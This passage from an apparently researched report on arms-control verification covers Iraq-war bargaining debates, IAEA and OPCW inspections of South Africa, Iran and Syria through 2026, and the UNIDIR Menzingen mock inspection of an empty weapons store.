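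If an independent inspectorate reported only whether the state had complied, the state could lose less by opening up. This works only if the state trusts the inspectorate to keep everything else secret, but US intelligence had used UNSCOM to spy on Iraq. Spaniel suggests that Saddam also had reason to doubt the threat of war before 2003, because the United States had answered earlier violations only with occasional air strikes. If the chance of attack in the example falls from 30% to 10%, an innocent state refuses whenever it would lose more than 10 by opening up.

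### Weapons that resemble civilian technology

Some technologies make the trade-off worse. Daley draws on work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who separate two properties that people often combine under the term "dual use". One is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. The other is how widely the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy.

A technology whose military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish raises τ_min. Spies and photographs may be enough to monitor a limit on battleships, because a battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship. But an inspector checking a fermenter has to get close, examine records and perhaps take samples. Wide integration lowers τ_max, because inspectors who visit many factories and bases see more secrets unrelated to the agreement.

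Military and civilian nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but the technology has relatively few uses, so states have been able to accept intrusive inspections at a limited set of sites. Aircraft are widely used, but military types are easier to recognise, so agreements can work with limited access. Arms control is hardest for technologies that are both widely used and hard to distinguish, such as drones or cyber weapons. In a comparison of 24 weapons technologies, it had failed for almost every one in this group. AI training clusters present the same trade-off.

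Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. Coe and Vaynman found that British officials thought naval inspections unnecessary because nobody could hide a large warship under construction. But civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to military production, so limits on aircraft would have required inspections. Britain opposed these partly because they would have revealed how weak its defences were.

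An innocent state's ordinary industry looks suspicious. The state can show inspectors that a vaccine plant makes vaccines today, but the accuser may still worry about what the plant made last month or could make next month. To ease that worry, the state would have to admit inspectors more often and to more places, which would put its security and its companies' trade secrets at greater risk.

### Did uncertainty cause the Iraq war?

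All these models assume that governments weigh evidence and costs sensibly. David Lake (2010), in *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory*, argued that neither the American nor the Iraqi government did so before the Iraq war. In bargaining theory, war is a failure to reach a settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. Lake accepted that the theory identified real problems, including Iraq's inability to credibly promise not to arm. But he thought officials on both sides had deluded themselves, and he called for a theory of war that included psychology.

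Debs and Monteiro answered that a rational government could have chosen the same war. Lake, replying on the international relations blog The Duck of Minerva, asked where the uncertainty in their model was supposed to be, since nearly everyone in the Bush administration was convinced that Iraq was developing banned weapons. He also asked why Saddam had obscured the facts for so long instead of trying to prove he had no such weapons.

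Debs and Monteiro replied that officials were not certain that Iraq was arming but could not rule it out. They accepted that misperception and Saddam's need to address several audiences played a part, but considered these factors "not necessary" for the war. They added that explaining the invasion did not mean defending it.

The disagreement over certainty makes little difference to how an accuser would act. An accuser that is 99% sure of guilt before a search with a detection probability of 0.8 is still about 95% sure after the search finds nothing. If it attacks whenever it is more than 20% sure, the detection probability would have to be above 99.7% for an empty search to stop it. Why the accuser was so sure to begin with matters more, and Lake's argument is stronger on this point because the models take the initial belief as given. Debs and Monteiro concede that their framework cannot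 explain the origin of preferences either, and that the Bush administration demanded an exceptionally high standard of evidence.

Lake also argues persuasively that the administration counted the cost of removing Saddam but not the cost of governing Iraq afterwards. If the attack in the example really costs 60, the threshold rises to 60%, and an accuser that starts out 50% sure of the state's guilt should not attack, even without a search. An accuser that mistakenly puts the cost at 20 will attack an innocent state even after a fairly good search, though its reasoning is otherwise sound.

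Spaniel made a different objection, that even if inspectors cannot prove absence, they can make a program more expensive by closing off the cheapest places to build it. In the simple game above, raising the cost of a program from 10 to 40 lowers the rate of attack from 80% to 20%. Spaniel argued that by mid-February 2003, 100,000 US troops in Kuwait had convinced Saddam that the threat was real, and Iraq opened up. If uncertainty had caused the war, the United States should then have negotiated, but it invaded the next month.

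Debs and Monteiro responded that Blix's reports remained ambiguous until the war began. They also argued that even if the United States had known in March 2003 that Iraq had no program, the fear of missing a later one might have been enough to cause war. This would have made Iraq's task much harder, because only continued monitoring that the United States trusted to work could have addressed that fear.

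Lake has not abandoned bargaining theory. In *Paradigm Shift*, Lake and Wan (2025) say the prevailing view is now that war is a failure of bargaining. Butt (2019) raises a more basic doubt about applying the theory to Iraq. The administration's public case for war rested mainly on banned weapons, but Butt points out that this does not establish that they were its actual reason. If they were not, better evidence from Iraq might have weakened support abroad for the invasion without changing the administration's decision.

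## 1991 to 2026: how South Africa, Iran and Syria fared when asked for a full account

South Africa, Iran and Syria had to account for secret weapons programs, as Iraq did, and inspectors reached a different verdict in each case. South Africa built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before inspectors arrived. Iran has always denied trying to build one. Syria gave up a large chemical arsenal in 2013 and 2014, but its forces later used sarin again.

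| | South Africa | Iran | Syria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons in question | Nuclear | Nuclear | Chemical |
| Who started the disclosure | Its own government, after dismantling the bombs | Exiles, foreign intelligence agencies and the IAEA | The old government under threat of air strikes, then the new one |
| Surviving records | Thousands of plant records, but few weapons documents | Many weapons documents, which Israel stole in 2018 | Incomplete |
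| Access | Every site inspectors asked to see | Often late, and none to the bombed sites since June 2025 | Limited until December 2024, then much wider |
| Unresolved | Minor uranium accounts | Undeclared material, centrifuges and the enriched uranium stock | 19 of 26 issues when the old government fell |
| Verdict | Evidence consistent with the declaration (1993) | Non-compliance (2025) | Declaration not accurate or complete |

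### South Africa's uranium account

South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. On 30 October it gave the IAEA a declaration of all its nuclear material, and the agency's member states asked for a check that the declaration was complete. The government did not mention that it had built bombs. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, a US research group, the treaty did not oblige it to reveal past weapons work. Waldo Stumpf, who ran the state's Atomic Energy Corporation, said the government had feared confrontational inspections like those in Iraq.

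The IAEA team concentrated on two enrichment plants. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that bombs need. An enrichment plant separates it into a small amount of product with more uranium-235 and a large amount of depleted uranium with less. The total amount of uranium-235 stays the same, so

F·x_F = P·x_P + T·x_T

where F, P and T are the weights of the natural uranium, the product and the depleted uranium, and each x is the share of uranium-235 in that material. If the two sides differ, someone may have left enriched uranium out of the account.

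Small errors matter a great deal in this sum. Suppose a plant takes in 100 tonnes of natural uranium and declares 458 kg of product enriched to 90%. It should also have about 99.5 tonnes of depleted uranium containing 0.3% uranium-235. If staff misjudge that 0.3% by only 0.025 percentage points, the balance shifts by 25 kg of uranium-235, the amount the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb.

The uranium accounts did not balance at either South African plant. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) offers the innocent explanation that managers had measured the valuable enriched product carefully but had no formal program for checking measurements of depleted uranium, because it was worth little. But the accounts would also have failed to balance if South Africa had concealed enriched uranium.

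The team therefore turned to records that the plants had kept for other reasons. South Africa first offered the operating records of the pilot plant, which had made highly enriched uranium from 1978 to 1989. When the team said this was not enough, the government added the accounts of both plants, details of imports, its own past calculations of losses, and the pilot plant's electricity use since 1980. Safeguards agreements require states to keep records for only five years, but many of South Africa's went back to the mid-1970s.

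Inspectors checked records at random and looked closely at periods when production had changed. The pilot plant's electricity use, the running time of its equipment and its registers of material agreed with each other and with the declared output over 15 years. To hide extra production, officials would have had to falsify all these records consistently. The inspectors also measured many samples of the uranium. South Africa withheld one set of papers, the shipping documents for some imported uranium, to protect the suppliers.

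In September 1992 the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence that the declaration was incomplete, though the two balances still showed discrepancies. Its inspectors had seen every site they asked to see, including Vastrap, an air force target range in the Kalahari desert that they had chosen themselves. There they took samples and saw a metal building, which their hosts described as a store and workshop. They reported no evidence that anyone had tested a nuclear device there. No one had, but South Africa had dug two shafts at the site in the 1970s for underground nuclear tests, a purpose the inspectors missed.

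### What the disclosure of 1993 added

On 24 March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built nuclear weapons and dismantled them. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), South Africa had completed six devices and part of a seventh when it stopped production in November 1989. By 6 September 1991, ten days before its safeguards agreement took effect, crews had melted down all the highly enriched uranium from the weapons and returned it to the Atomic Energy Corporation. The October 1991 declaration therefore already included this uranium, so it could be complete without mentioning the bombs.

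Like Iraq, South Africa had dismantled its weapons without inspectors present and destroyed program documents. De Klerk ordered the documents destroyed on 17 March 1993, and officials finished on 23 March, the day before the announcement. There was a good reason to destroy bomb designs, since they could help someone else build a bomb. The IAEA agreed, and recommended that South Africa keep the remaining archive records for only three more months, in case of further questions, and then destroy them too. Destroying records to stop bomb designs from spreading can also remove evidence that inspectors need to verify disarmament.

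But the uranium records had survived. The team compared the weapons makers' dismantling records with the corporation's accounts and concluded that all the highly enriched uranium supplied for weapons had come back. Inspectors also matched the identification numbers on leftover weapon parts with logbooks from when the weapons were built.

For the pilot plant, the team examined many thousands of operating records, along with technical reports on chemical losses peculiar to the plant's process. These explained enough of the discrepancy for the IAEA to judge the rest consistent with ordinary uncertainty. The team also worked out how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced, given how it had run, and found this consistent with the declared amount. This check was especially useful for testing whether the declaration was complete, because it put an upper limit on production instead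 of adding up what the state had chosen to list.

Some gaps remained. Nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into experimental devices, because staff had regarded it as ordinary metal. South Africa also had no records of how crews dismantled the first device, which it had built for a demonstration test. The discrepancy at the second enrichment plant was still unresolved in September 1993. The team had given it lower priority because that plant was designed to make fuel for power stations.

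The conclusion about bomb material relied mainly on records. Since a nuclear bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, accounting for the uranium also put an upper limit on how many bombs South Africa could still have. Plutonium was less of a concern because the country's reactors had been under IAEA inspection since they were built.

The conclusion that South Africa had no hidden plants depended more on trust. The IAEA said it had no information suggesting that any existed, and South Africa gave inspectors a standing invitation to visit any site connected with the old program. The party that had built the bombs was still in power, so inspectors were relying on a change of policy alone. They had reasons to believe in that change, since the government had confessed to more than the treaty required and had opened sites that inspectors chose. Ten years later Blix contrasted this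 conduct with Iraq's. Von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, who worked for the IAEA, wrote that the task had required broad cooperation from South Africa, including access to closed plants and their archives.

### The Additional Protocol and the "broader conclusion"

South Africa had volunteered much of this access. Iraq's secret nuclear program had shown the weakness of inspecting only declared sites, and after 1991 the IAEA began to use satellite images, dust samples and information from other governments. But it needed new legal rights to see more of a state's nuclear industry, so in May 1997 its board approved the model Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its existing agreement with the agency.

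A state that accepts the protocol must declare much more, including uranium mines, the manufacture of centrifuge parts, and research that involves no nuclear material. This makes a secret enrichment plant harder to hide, because the state must also leave the plant's uranium and centrifuges out of its accounts of mines and workshops. Inspectors can visit many of the declared places at 24 hours' notice and take samples. They can also ask to go elsewhere in the country to resolve a question, but they cannot search any building they like.

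The protocol also allows the IAEA to draw the "broader conclusion" that *all* of a state's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For a state with only the basic agreement, the IAEA normally concludes at most that the *declared* material did.

The conclusion means only that the IAEA has found no sign of diversion or undeclared work, although it sounds absolute. The agency does not attach a detection probability to the conclusion, reviews it each year and can withdraw it. In *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020), the IAEA reported that it could no longer draw the conclusion for one state that had previously received it, but this did not mean it had found a weapons program there.

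South Africa adopted the protocol in September 2002, according to the Belfer Center's *Verifying Dismantlement South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*. It later moved to "integrated safeguards", according to Hiroshima for Peace's assessment of the country. The IAEA uses this lighter inspection schedule only after it has drawn the broader conclusion, so South Africa had to accept more access before it could have fewer routine inspections.

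Iran signed the protocol in December 2003 but never ratified it. It applied the protocol voluntarily until February 2006, and again from 2016 to February 2021 under a deal with six world powers.

### Iran and the file that closed in 2015

The disclosure in Iran began in 2002, when an exile group revealed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz. Other governments later gave the IAEA documents about suspected weapons research. Iran said the documents were fabricated. By 2011 the agency had sorted its suspicions, which it called "possible military dimensions", into 12 areas, from detonators to fitting a warhead on a missile.

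On 14 July 2015 Iran and the six powers agreed to limit its nuclear program in return for sanctions relief. The same day, the IAEA and Iran signed a timetable for settling questions about all 12 areas by the end of the year. Iran had a month to explain itself, the agency had another month to ask questions, and all meetings and visits had to finish by 15 October.

Iran kept to the timetable, but its answers were often weak. It said it had developed fast-acting detonators to prevent accidents, and cited five accidents as evidence. The IAEA found that these accidents did not fit the dates of the detonator program and were unrelated to it. Iran then cited six more, at least one of which did not seem to involve a detonator.

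Iran had also altered some of the evidence. In February 2012 the IAEA asked to visit a building at Parchin, a military complex, where it suspected Iran had installed a steel chamber for testing explosives. Over the next three years, satellite images showed Iran replacing walls and part of the roof, demolishing five nearby structures and scraping away soil. When the agency's head entered the building in September 2015, there was no chamber. Iran said it had always stored chemicals for explosives there, but samples showed no trace of them. This contradicted Iran's account but did not prove that the building had held a test chamber. The agency said the alterations had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify what had happened.

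The IAEA still reached definite findings in its *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015). It judged that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear bomb until the end of 2003 and had continued some of the work afterwards. The work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring some skills. The agency had no credible indications of such work after 2009.

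On 15 December 2015 the IAEA's board adopted a resolution on the assessment and closed its consideration of the file, as World Nuclear News' *IAEA adopts final assessment on Iranian nuclear program* (2015) reports. This was a political decision, made while Iran had not admitted to a weapons program and the Parchin question remained unanswered. But the evidence indicated that the main effort had ended 12 years earlier, and governments accepted some doubt about the past in return for better monitoring. Closing the file also helped the nuclear deal go ahead.

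One small item in the 2015 assessment later became important. In 2011 inspectors had found a possible gap of several kilograms of natural uranium in the records of metal-making experiments at Tehran's Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratory. The IAEA reassessed the gap in 2014 and judged it to be within measurement uncertainty.

### The undeclared sites

In 2018 Israeli agents stole a large archive of nuclear documents from a warehouse in Tehran. The following year, the IAEA began asking Iran about four undeclared sites. The IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors visited three of them in 2019 and 2020 and found particles of processed uranium at each. Iran had long since removed buildings and soil from the fourth, Lavisan-Shian.

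In May 2025, the agency concluded in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) that three of the sites had belonged to an "undeclared structured nuclear program" that ran until the early 2000s (quoted in The Jakarta Post's *IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran*, 2025). It also concluded that Iran kept material or contaminated equipment from the program at the fourth site, Turquzabad, from 2009 to 2018. The agency did not know where it went after that.

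*Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) connects these findings with the laboratory gap. According to the paper, the IAEA now believed that the laboratory experiments had produced about 10 kg of undeclared uranium metal, and that scientists had used some of it at Lavisan-Shian in 2003 to make neutron sources, which start the chain reaction in a bomb. The agency could not tell whether the rest was still missing, had been used in other experiments or had been mixed with declared material.

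Ten kilograms of natural uranium is far too little for a bomb, and the 2014 judgment may have been reasonable as a matter of measurement. But "within the uncertainty" meant only that an error could explain the gap. When new evidence suggested that someone had taken the uranium, that could explain the gap too.

Albright and his co-authors wanted the board to refer Iran to the UN Security Council, and they criticised the IAEA for understating how long weapons work had continued. They also note that when the agency labelled its questions about Lavisan-Shian and another site, Marivan, "no longer outstanding", it explained that this did not mean they were resolved. They report that the IAEA had conclusive evidence that Iran had obtained confidential agency documents, including questions that inspectors planned to ask, which made any answers Iran had time to rehearse weaker evidence.

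Iran replied that its security services had found further clues that sabotage or some other malicious act had contaminated the sites. That could explain stray particles, but not the satellite images of containers moving in and out of Turquzabad for years.

On 12 June 2025 the board found that Iran's failure to cooperate over undeclared material and sites amounted to non-compliance with its safeguards agreement.

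### How inspectors lost track of Iran's program

Continuity of knowledge is the IAEA's term for an unbroken record of what has happened to an item since inspectors last measured it. If inspectors weigh a cylinder of uranium and seal it, they can later check the seal instead of weighing the cylinder again. Cameras provide a similar record of a workshop. If the record is broken, inspectors have to start their count again, and they may never learn what someone made or removed during the gap.

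Iran's record became incomplete in stages. The United States left the nuclear deal in 2018, and in February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and closed its centrifuge workshops to inspectors. In June 2022 it removed the cameras and other equipment installed under the deal. The IAEA (2025) said it had lost continuity of knowledge about centrifuges, their main parts, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, and could not restore it. Without a reliable count of centrifuges, nobody outside Iran can calculate how large a hidden enrichment plant could be.

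Until June 2025, inspectors could still visit the declared enrichment plants and measure the uranium there. On 12 June, the day of the board's finding, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The agency planned to inspect it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that day. The United States joined the bombing on 22 June, and the IAEA had withdrawn its inspectors by the end of the month.

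The IAEA estimated that Iran then had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, and the agency had verified 432.9 kg of it. The uranium was enough for ten nuclear weapons if enriched further, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. The IAEA aims to check such material every month because a state could quickly turn it into a bomb.

In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on steps for resuming inspections. Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed another resolution. The IAEA reported in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) that by 27 February 2026 inspectors had returned at least once to every undamaged site that held nuclear material, but to none of the bombed ones. Satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had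 stored highly enriched uranium, but the agency could not tell what the vehicles were doing.

The next day the United States and Israel attacked again, starting a new war, and the IAEA stopped its inspections. By early June inspectors had returned only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026). The agency could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was. It said it could not give credible assurance that Iran had no undeclared nuclear work unless Iran applied the Additional Protocol.

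Little had changed by November. The IAEA said it still did not know the exact location of the Isfahan enrichment plant or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reports that the only inspections in the previous quarter had again been at Bushehr. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said no technical obstacle prevented access. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the agency suggested Iran take "incremental steps".

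Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, answered that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring meant "blaming the victim rather than the aggressor", according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from Press TV, an Iranian state outlet. Iran had told the IAEA in February that threats of further attack made normal inspections unfeasible, and that removing the threats would allow more cooperation. The agency replied that Iran's legal duty to cooperate did not depend on their removal.

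Iran stopped much of the monitoring years before anyone bombed its sites, and fear of attack does not explain why it removed cameras in 2022 or cleaned up old sites. But since June 2025, an inspection report that located surviving uranium could help an attacker choose a target. Iran would have this reason to refuse access whether it was building a bomb or only protecting uranium it wanted to bargain with. Its refusal is therefore weaker evidence of a weapons program than it would be in peacetime, though it leaves the IAEA unable to rule one out.

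The attacks made other evidence ambiguous too. After Israel bombed a nuclear-related site in northern Tehran in 2025, Iran quickly demolished the damaged buildings. The Institute for Science and International Security judged that Iran was probably removing traces of weapons research, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Iran clean-up likely to remove evidence of nuclear work*. Iran's record makes this plausible, but any government might clear away a bombed building in its capital.

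### Syria's chemical declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the convention. Ships carried the last of these out of the country in June 2014, and by January 2016 contractors and governments abroad had destroyed them all.

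Inspectors could count and weigh this stock, so they had good evidence that it was gone, but much less evidence that it was all Syria had. In 2014 the OPCW set up a team to examine Syria's declaration. Over the next decade the team raised 26 issues and had resolved seven of them when the government fell, although Syria had amended its declaration many times. In one case, Syria had declared that it never used one production plant, but the team concluded that workers had made nerve agent there or loaded it into weapons.

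There was also direct evidence. In April 2017, when Syria's sarin was supposed to be gone, a sarin attack killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. A joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible, which meant the government had either kept some sarin or the means to make it, or started making it again. Inspectors in Iraq never had an event like this and had to reason from missing papers.

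President Bashar al-Assad fled in December 2024. The new government promised to deal with whatever remained of the program. The head of the OPCW met with it in Damascus in February 2025, and inspectors began visiting sites in March. The OPCW had information about more than 100 places that might have been involved in chemical weapons work, about four times as many as the old government had declared. During 2025 its teams took samples, collected documents and interviewed people who had worked in the program.

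Syria's new leaders had little reason to protect Assad's secrets, so an accuser could reasonably believe them when they said they were hiding nothing. But they had not run the program, and many of the people who had run it had fled. Looters and Israeli air strikes had also hit military sites before inspectors arrived. Unlike South Africa's government, which could explain its own records in 1993, Syria's new government has to search for its predecessor's. Even if it is honest, it may not know what Assad's officers did with a particular bomb. At the end of 2025 the OPCW still could not confirm that Syria's declaration was complete.

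### How each kind of gap closed

Inspectors could resolve gaps in a country's account when they had records that staff had kept for ordinary business, and when the weapon depended on something measurable. The account of South Africa's highly enriched uranium met both conditions, as did part of Syria's account, since inspectors could weigh the chemicals it handed over. Iran's weapons research, most of which needed only computers, explosives and small amounts of natural uranium, met neither.

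Political decisions closed some of the remaining questions. The IAEA's board closed its inquiry into Iran's past weapons research in 2015 without an admission from Iran, and South Africa's missing records of natural uranium stopped mattering because nobody thought they concealed a bomb. The South African decision has held up better because inspectors had already accounted for the material that could have made the missing records dangerous, while in Iran the people, equipment and documents from the old program were still there. When the Israeli theft produced new information, the IAEA had to return to Iran's weapons research.

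Some gaps in Iran's nuclear record will probably never be filled. Iran removed soil at Lavisan-Shian that might have shown what happened there, and the IAEA has said it cannot reconstruct centrifuge production for the missing years. A future Iranian government could be as open as South Africa's was and still be unable to supply an independent count of those centrifuges.

Iran's stock of 60% enriched uranium is different because inspectors could weigh what remains and compare it with the June 2025 figure of 440.9 kg. But bombing may have buried or scattered some of it. If inspectors found only 400 kg, the missing 41 kg would be about enough for one weapon after further enrichment, and Iran would have to show that it was under the rubble.

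## 2018 to 2025: field tests of procedures for confirming absence

Inspectors in Iraq, South Africa, Iran and Syria tried to work out what a whole country had made and how much was left. Researchers at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) have worked on the smaller problem of showing that a particular bunker, missile or container holds no nuclear weapon. In 2023 they tested their procedures at a disused missile base in Switzerland.

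### Checking an empty place instead of a secret weapon

Nuclear warheads are hard to inspect because their designs are secret. An inspector who measures one closely enough to confirm that it is real may also learn how it works. *Evidence of absence* (Podvig, Snyder and Wan, 2018) proposed that a state move its warheads away from a base and let inspectors confirm that none remained there. The inspectors would never need to go near a warhead, and they could use methods that a state would not allow near one, such as passing radiation through a closed container.

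Nuclear powers have often withdrawn weapons from bases and whole countries, but Podvig and colleagues point out that nobody fully and directly verified any of these withdrawals. The United States removed its nuclear weapons from South Korea in the early 1990s and formally stated in 2005 that it had none there, but North Korea was still demanding their removal in 2016. Inspections of the bases would have given the United States evidence to offer besides its own statement.

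A state can bring weapons back to an empty store, so the proposal includes stronger steps, such as demolishing the store or altering aircraft so they cannot carry nuclear bombs. Even then, almost any airfield could receive a plane carrying nuclear weapons in an emergency. The method also deliberately does not address what happens to the warheads after they leave the base.

### The mock inspection at Menzingen

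On 8 March 2023, UNIDIR and its partners, including the Swiss Armed Forces and Princeton University, held a mock inspection near the town of Menzingen. *Menzingen Verification Experiment* (Podvig, 2023) describes the site as a former air-defence base of about 600 by 400 metres, with 32 small hardened bunkers. For the exercise, it served as a nuclear weapons store under an imaginary treaty that required the United States and Russia to move their shorter-range nuclear weapons to central depots. Six people acted as inspectors, six as hosts and six as observers.

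UNIDIR adapted the protocol from existing arms control treaties. Inspectors give at least 24 hours' notice before they enter the country, but name the site only after they arrive. Within an hour, the hosts must stop moving anything large enough to hold a weapon. They supply a diagram that marks each building as either a possible weapons store or "auxiliary", meaning unsuitable for weapons. The inspectors walk around the site to check the diagram, choose two possible stores to enter, and may select up to three sensitive items for a closer look.

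The team bought satellite images to check the diagram before the inspection. Cloud hid the site in the preceding days, so analysts relied on a coarse image from 24 February and older pictures from Google Earth. These still showed several structures that were missing from the diagram. The team also wanted to see whether the hosts were removing anything before the inspectors came, but only two of the six commercial providers it approached could offer suitable times. The evening before the inspection, a radar satellite, which can see through cloud, detected what may have been a vehicle on an exit ramp, but could not show what it was carrying.

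The inspectors found an unmarked bunker that the hosts said was part of the launch control system and refused to open. After photographing and measuring the door, the inspectors concluded that the bunker was identical to those marked as possible stores. They also judged that a row of "auxiliary" garages could hold weapons. The script had told the hosts to refuse entry to some buildings on the assumption that they contained secret equipment, but the inspectors could not check this innocent explanation. Podvig recommends dropping the two categories and opening every building, with any secret equipment covered.

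The inspectors followed a script that specified which bunkers to enter and which items to test, though in a real inspection they would have chosen these themselves. The hosts had assigned each item to one of four categories, which determined how the inspectors could examine it.

| Category | Type of item | How inspectors check it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Items the hosts are willing to show | Look inside, measure, read markings |
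| B | Small closed containers | Count neutrons |
| C | Larger containers that might hide shielding | Measure gamma rays, using a reference source to check for shielding |
| D | A raised storage vault under a soft cover | Measure it and have the hosts press in the cover |

Simple methods worked surprisingly well. One inspector partly lifted a long plastic box and estimated that it weighed less than 100 kg, a strong sign that it held no nuclear weapon. The box also sounded empty when a host tapped on it.

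### Why an empty container failed

For the radiation tests, a Swiss government laboratory prepared four containers in separate bunkers. It put a neutron source in one and depleted uranium in another, and left two empty. The inspectors did not know which were which. *Ceci N'est Pas Une Bombe* (Lepowsky, Kreutle and colleagues, 2023) reports the results.

The neutron test starts with a count of the background, the neutrons that are present anyway. The inspectors then count for the same time beside the container and record an anomaly if the result is above

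R = B + 4√B

where B is the background count. At Menzingen B was 13, so R was 28 after rounding up. The gamma test has a similar alarm level, but uses counts above the background and examines separate energy bands for uranium and plutonium.

| Container | Measurement | Count | Alarm level | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutron source | Neutrons | 4,485 | 28 | Anomaly |
| Empty | Neutrons | 45 | 28 | Anomaly |
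| Depleted uranium | Gamma, uranium band | 1,744 | 52 | Anomaly |
| Empty | Gamma, uranium band | 0 | 58 | Passed |
| Empty | Gamma, plutonium band | 130 | 146 | Passed |

The second row shows a false alarm. Neutrons had leaked in from the source in the next bunker. Once the team removed all the sources, the count in the empty container's bunker fell to 1.5. The inspectors had measured the background outdoors because they could not move the container out of the bunker. If they had measured it inside, without the container, B would have been about 45 and the alarm level 72, and the container would have passed. Repeating the test would not have helped, because the neighbouring source would have caused the same error each time.

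The measurement in the last row nearly produced another false alarm. The team had pointed the gamma detector at a wall to measure the background and then at the doors to measure the container. The reading rose by about 7%, probably because the detector was facing a different direction.

A dishonest host could exploit the same weakness by hiding a radiation source nearby while inspectors measure the background, then removing it. At Menzingen, a hidden source that raised the background count to 4,225 would have set the alarm level at 4,485, so the container with the neutron source would have passed. Lepowsky and colleagues suggest that future agreements let inspectors move items before measuring them. Inspectors could also search the walls and floor for hidden sources.

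Because of the false alarm, the inspectors reported that they could not confirm the absence of nuclear weapons at the site. Under a real treaty, the report would have gone to a joint commission, and the inspecting government would have weighed it alongside its own intelligence. But even an honest state would have entered that discussion with an anomaly already reported at its site.

### One declared site on one day

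Even without the false alarm, the inspectors would have looked inside only two of the 32 storage bunkers. Choosing two at random would have given them about a 6% chance of finding weapons if they were in one bunker, and about a 76% chance if they were in half of them. The hosts would also have had at least a day's warning. Podvig argues that emptying a real store in that time would take several vehicles and many guards, and that the hosts could never be sure no satellite was watching. This makes cheating risky, but the Menzingen exercise did not measure the risk, because the hosts were following a script and not trying to hide a weapon.

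The method covers a small number of known places. Russia has about 35 nuclear weapons stores at or near its bases and 12 larger central ones, and the United States is believed to keep nuclear bombs at six air bases in Europe. These stores are easy to recognise from above, and both countries have good reasons to keep their weapons in them, including security and maintenance. But a state with a covert program might keep its only bomb in an ordinary warehouse. Podvig accepts that inspectors would need the right to make challenge inspections of almost any building to confirm absence across a whole country. The IAEA therefore has to use many other kinds of evidence when it draws a conclusion about a whole state.

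A state might also store the nuclear parts of its weapons separately. In the 1980s, some people in the United States proposed warheads with nuclear parts that crews could insert later. Lepowsky and colleagues warn that inspectors might therefore have to check even fairly small containers.

### What radiation reveals and other weapons do not

The plutonium or highly enriched uranium in a nuclear bomb emits radiation that its owner cannot stop. Plutonium emits enough neutrons to count from outside a container. Uranium emits far fewer, but even weapon-grade uranium contains some uranium-238, whose decay produces gamma rays of a known energy. Shielding can block this radiation, so the test for these gamma rays first measures how much radiation from a reference source gets through the container. If too little gets through, the result is "inconclusive".

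A sealed drum of mustard agent or a flask of anthrax spores has no comparable signal. Inspectors usually have to open it and take a sample, and a cleaned fermenter may contain nothing to sample. A switched-off AI chip is just as hard to detect through a closed crate. Even if inspectors open the crate, the chips alone do not show whether the state has broken a compute cap.

The visual checks from Menzingen would still be useful, since inspectors can see that a hall contains no drums or servers. Checking what happens inside a working data centre requires other methods.

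Radiation is a clear sign of a nuclear weapon only where nothing else radioactive should be present. In 2026 the Secure World Foundation, a space policy organisation, published a report on verifying the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. One difficulty it covers is telling a weapon from a legitimate nuclear power system.

### Proving compliance without a treaty

The Menzingen protocol requires a treaty and another government willing to send inspectors. In 2023, Russia suspended its part in New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Both countries promised to keep to the treaty's limits, but inspections and data exchanges stopped. Patton and Podvig (2025), in *Verification Without a Treaty*, suggest that a state in this position could prove its compliance by itself, an approach they call "demonstrative verification". The state makes a specific promise, publishes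 its procedure for proving that it is keeping it, and relies on evidence anyone can check, such as commercial satellite images. *Projects on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2025), a list of related research, adds that independent observers could take part.

In their main example, a state with 300 missile silos promises to keep missiles in no more than 100 of them. It wants to prove this without revealing which silos are empty, and proceeds as follows:

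1. It publishes the names and coordinates of all 300 silos.
2. It makes a secret list of 200 empty silos and adds a long random number to each entry.
3. It publishes a "hash" of each entry, a code computed from the text. Outsiders cannot work back from the code to the silo, but if the state later changes the entry, the code will no longer match.
4. The day before a demonstration, a public source of random numbers selects two entries. One candidate is a service at the University of Chile that uses earthquake signals and data from Santiago's public transport. The state reveals both entries, and anyone can check them against the published codes.
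5. A further random choice picks one of the two silos, and the state opens it the next day in front of a live camera or passing satellites.

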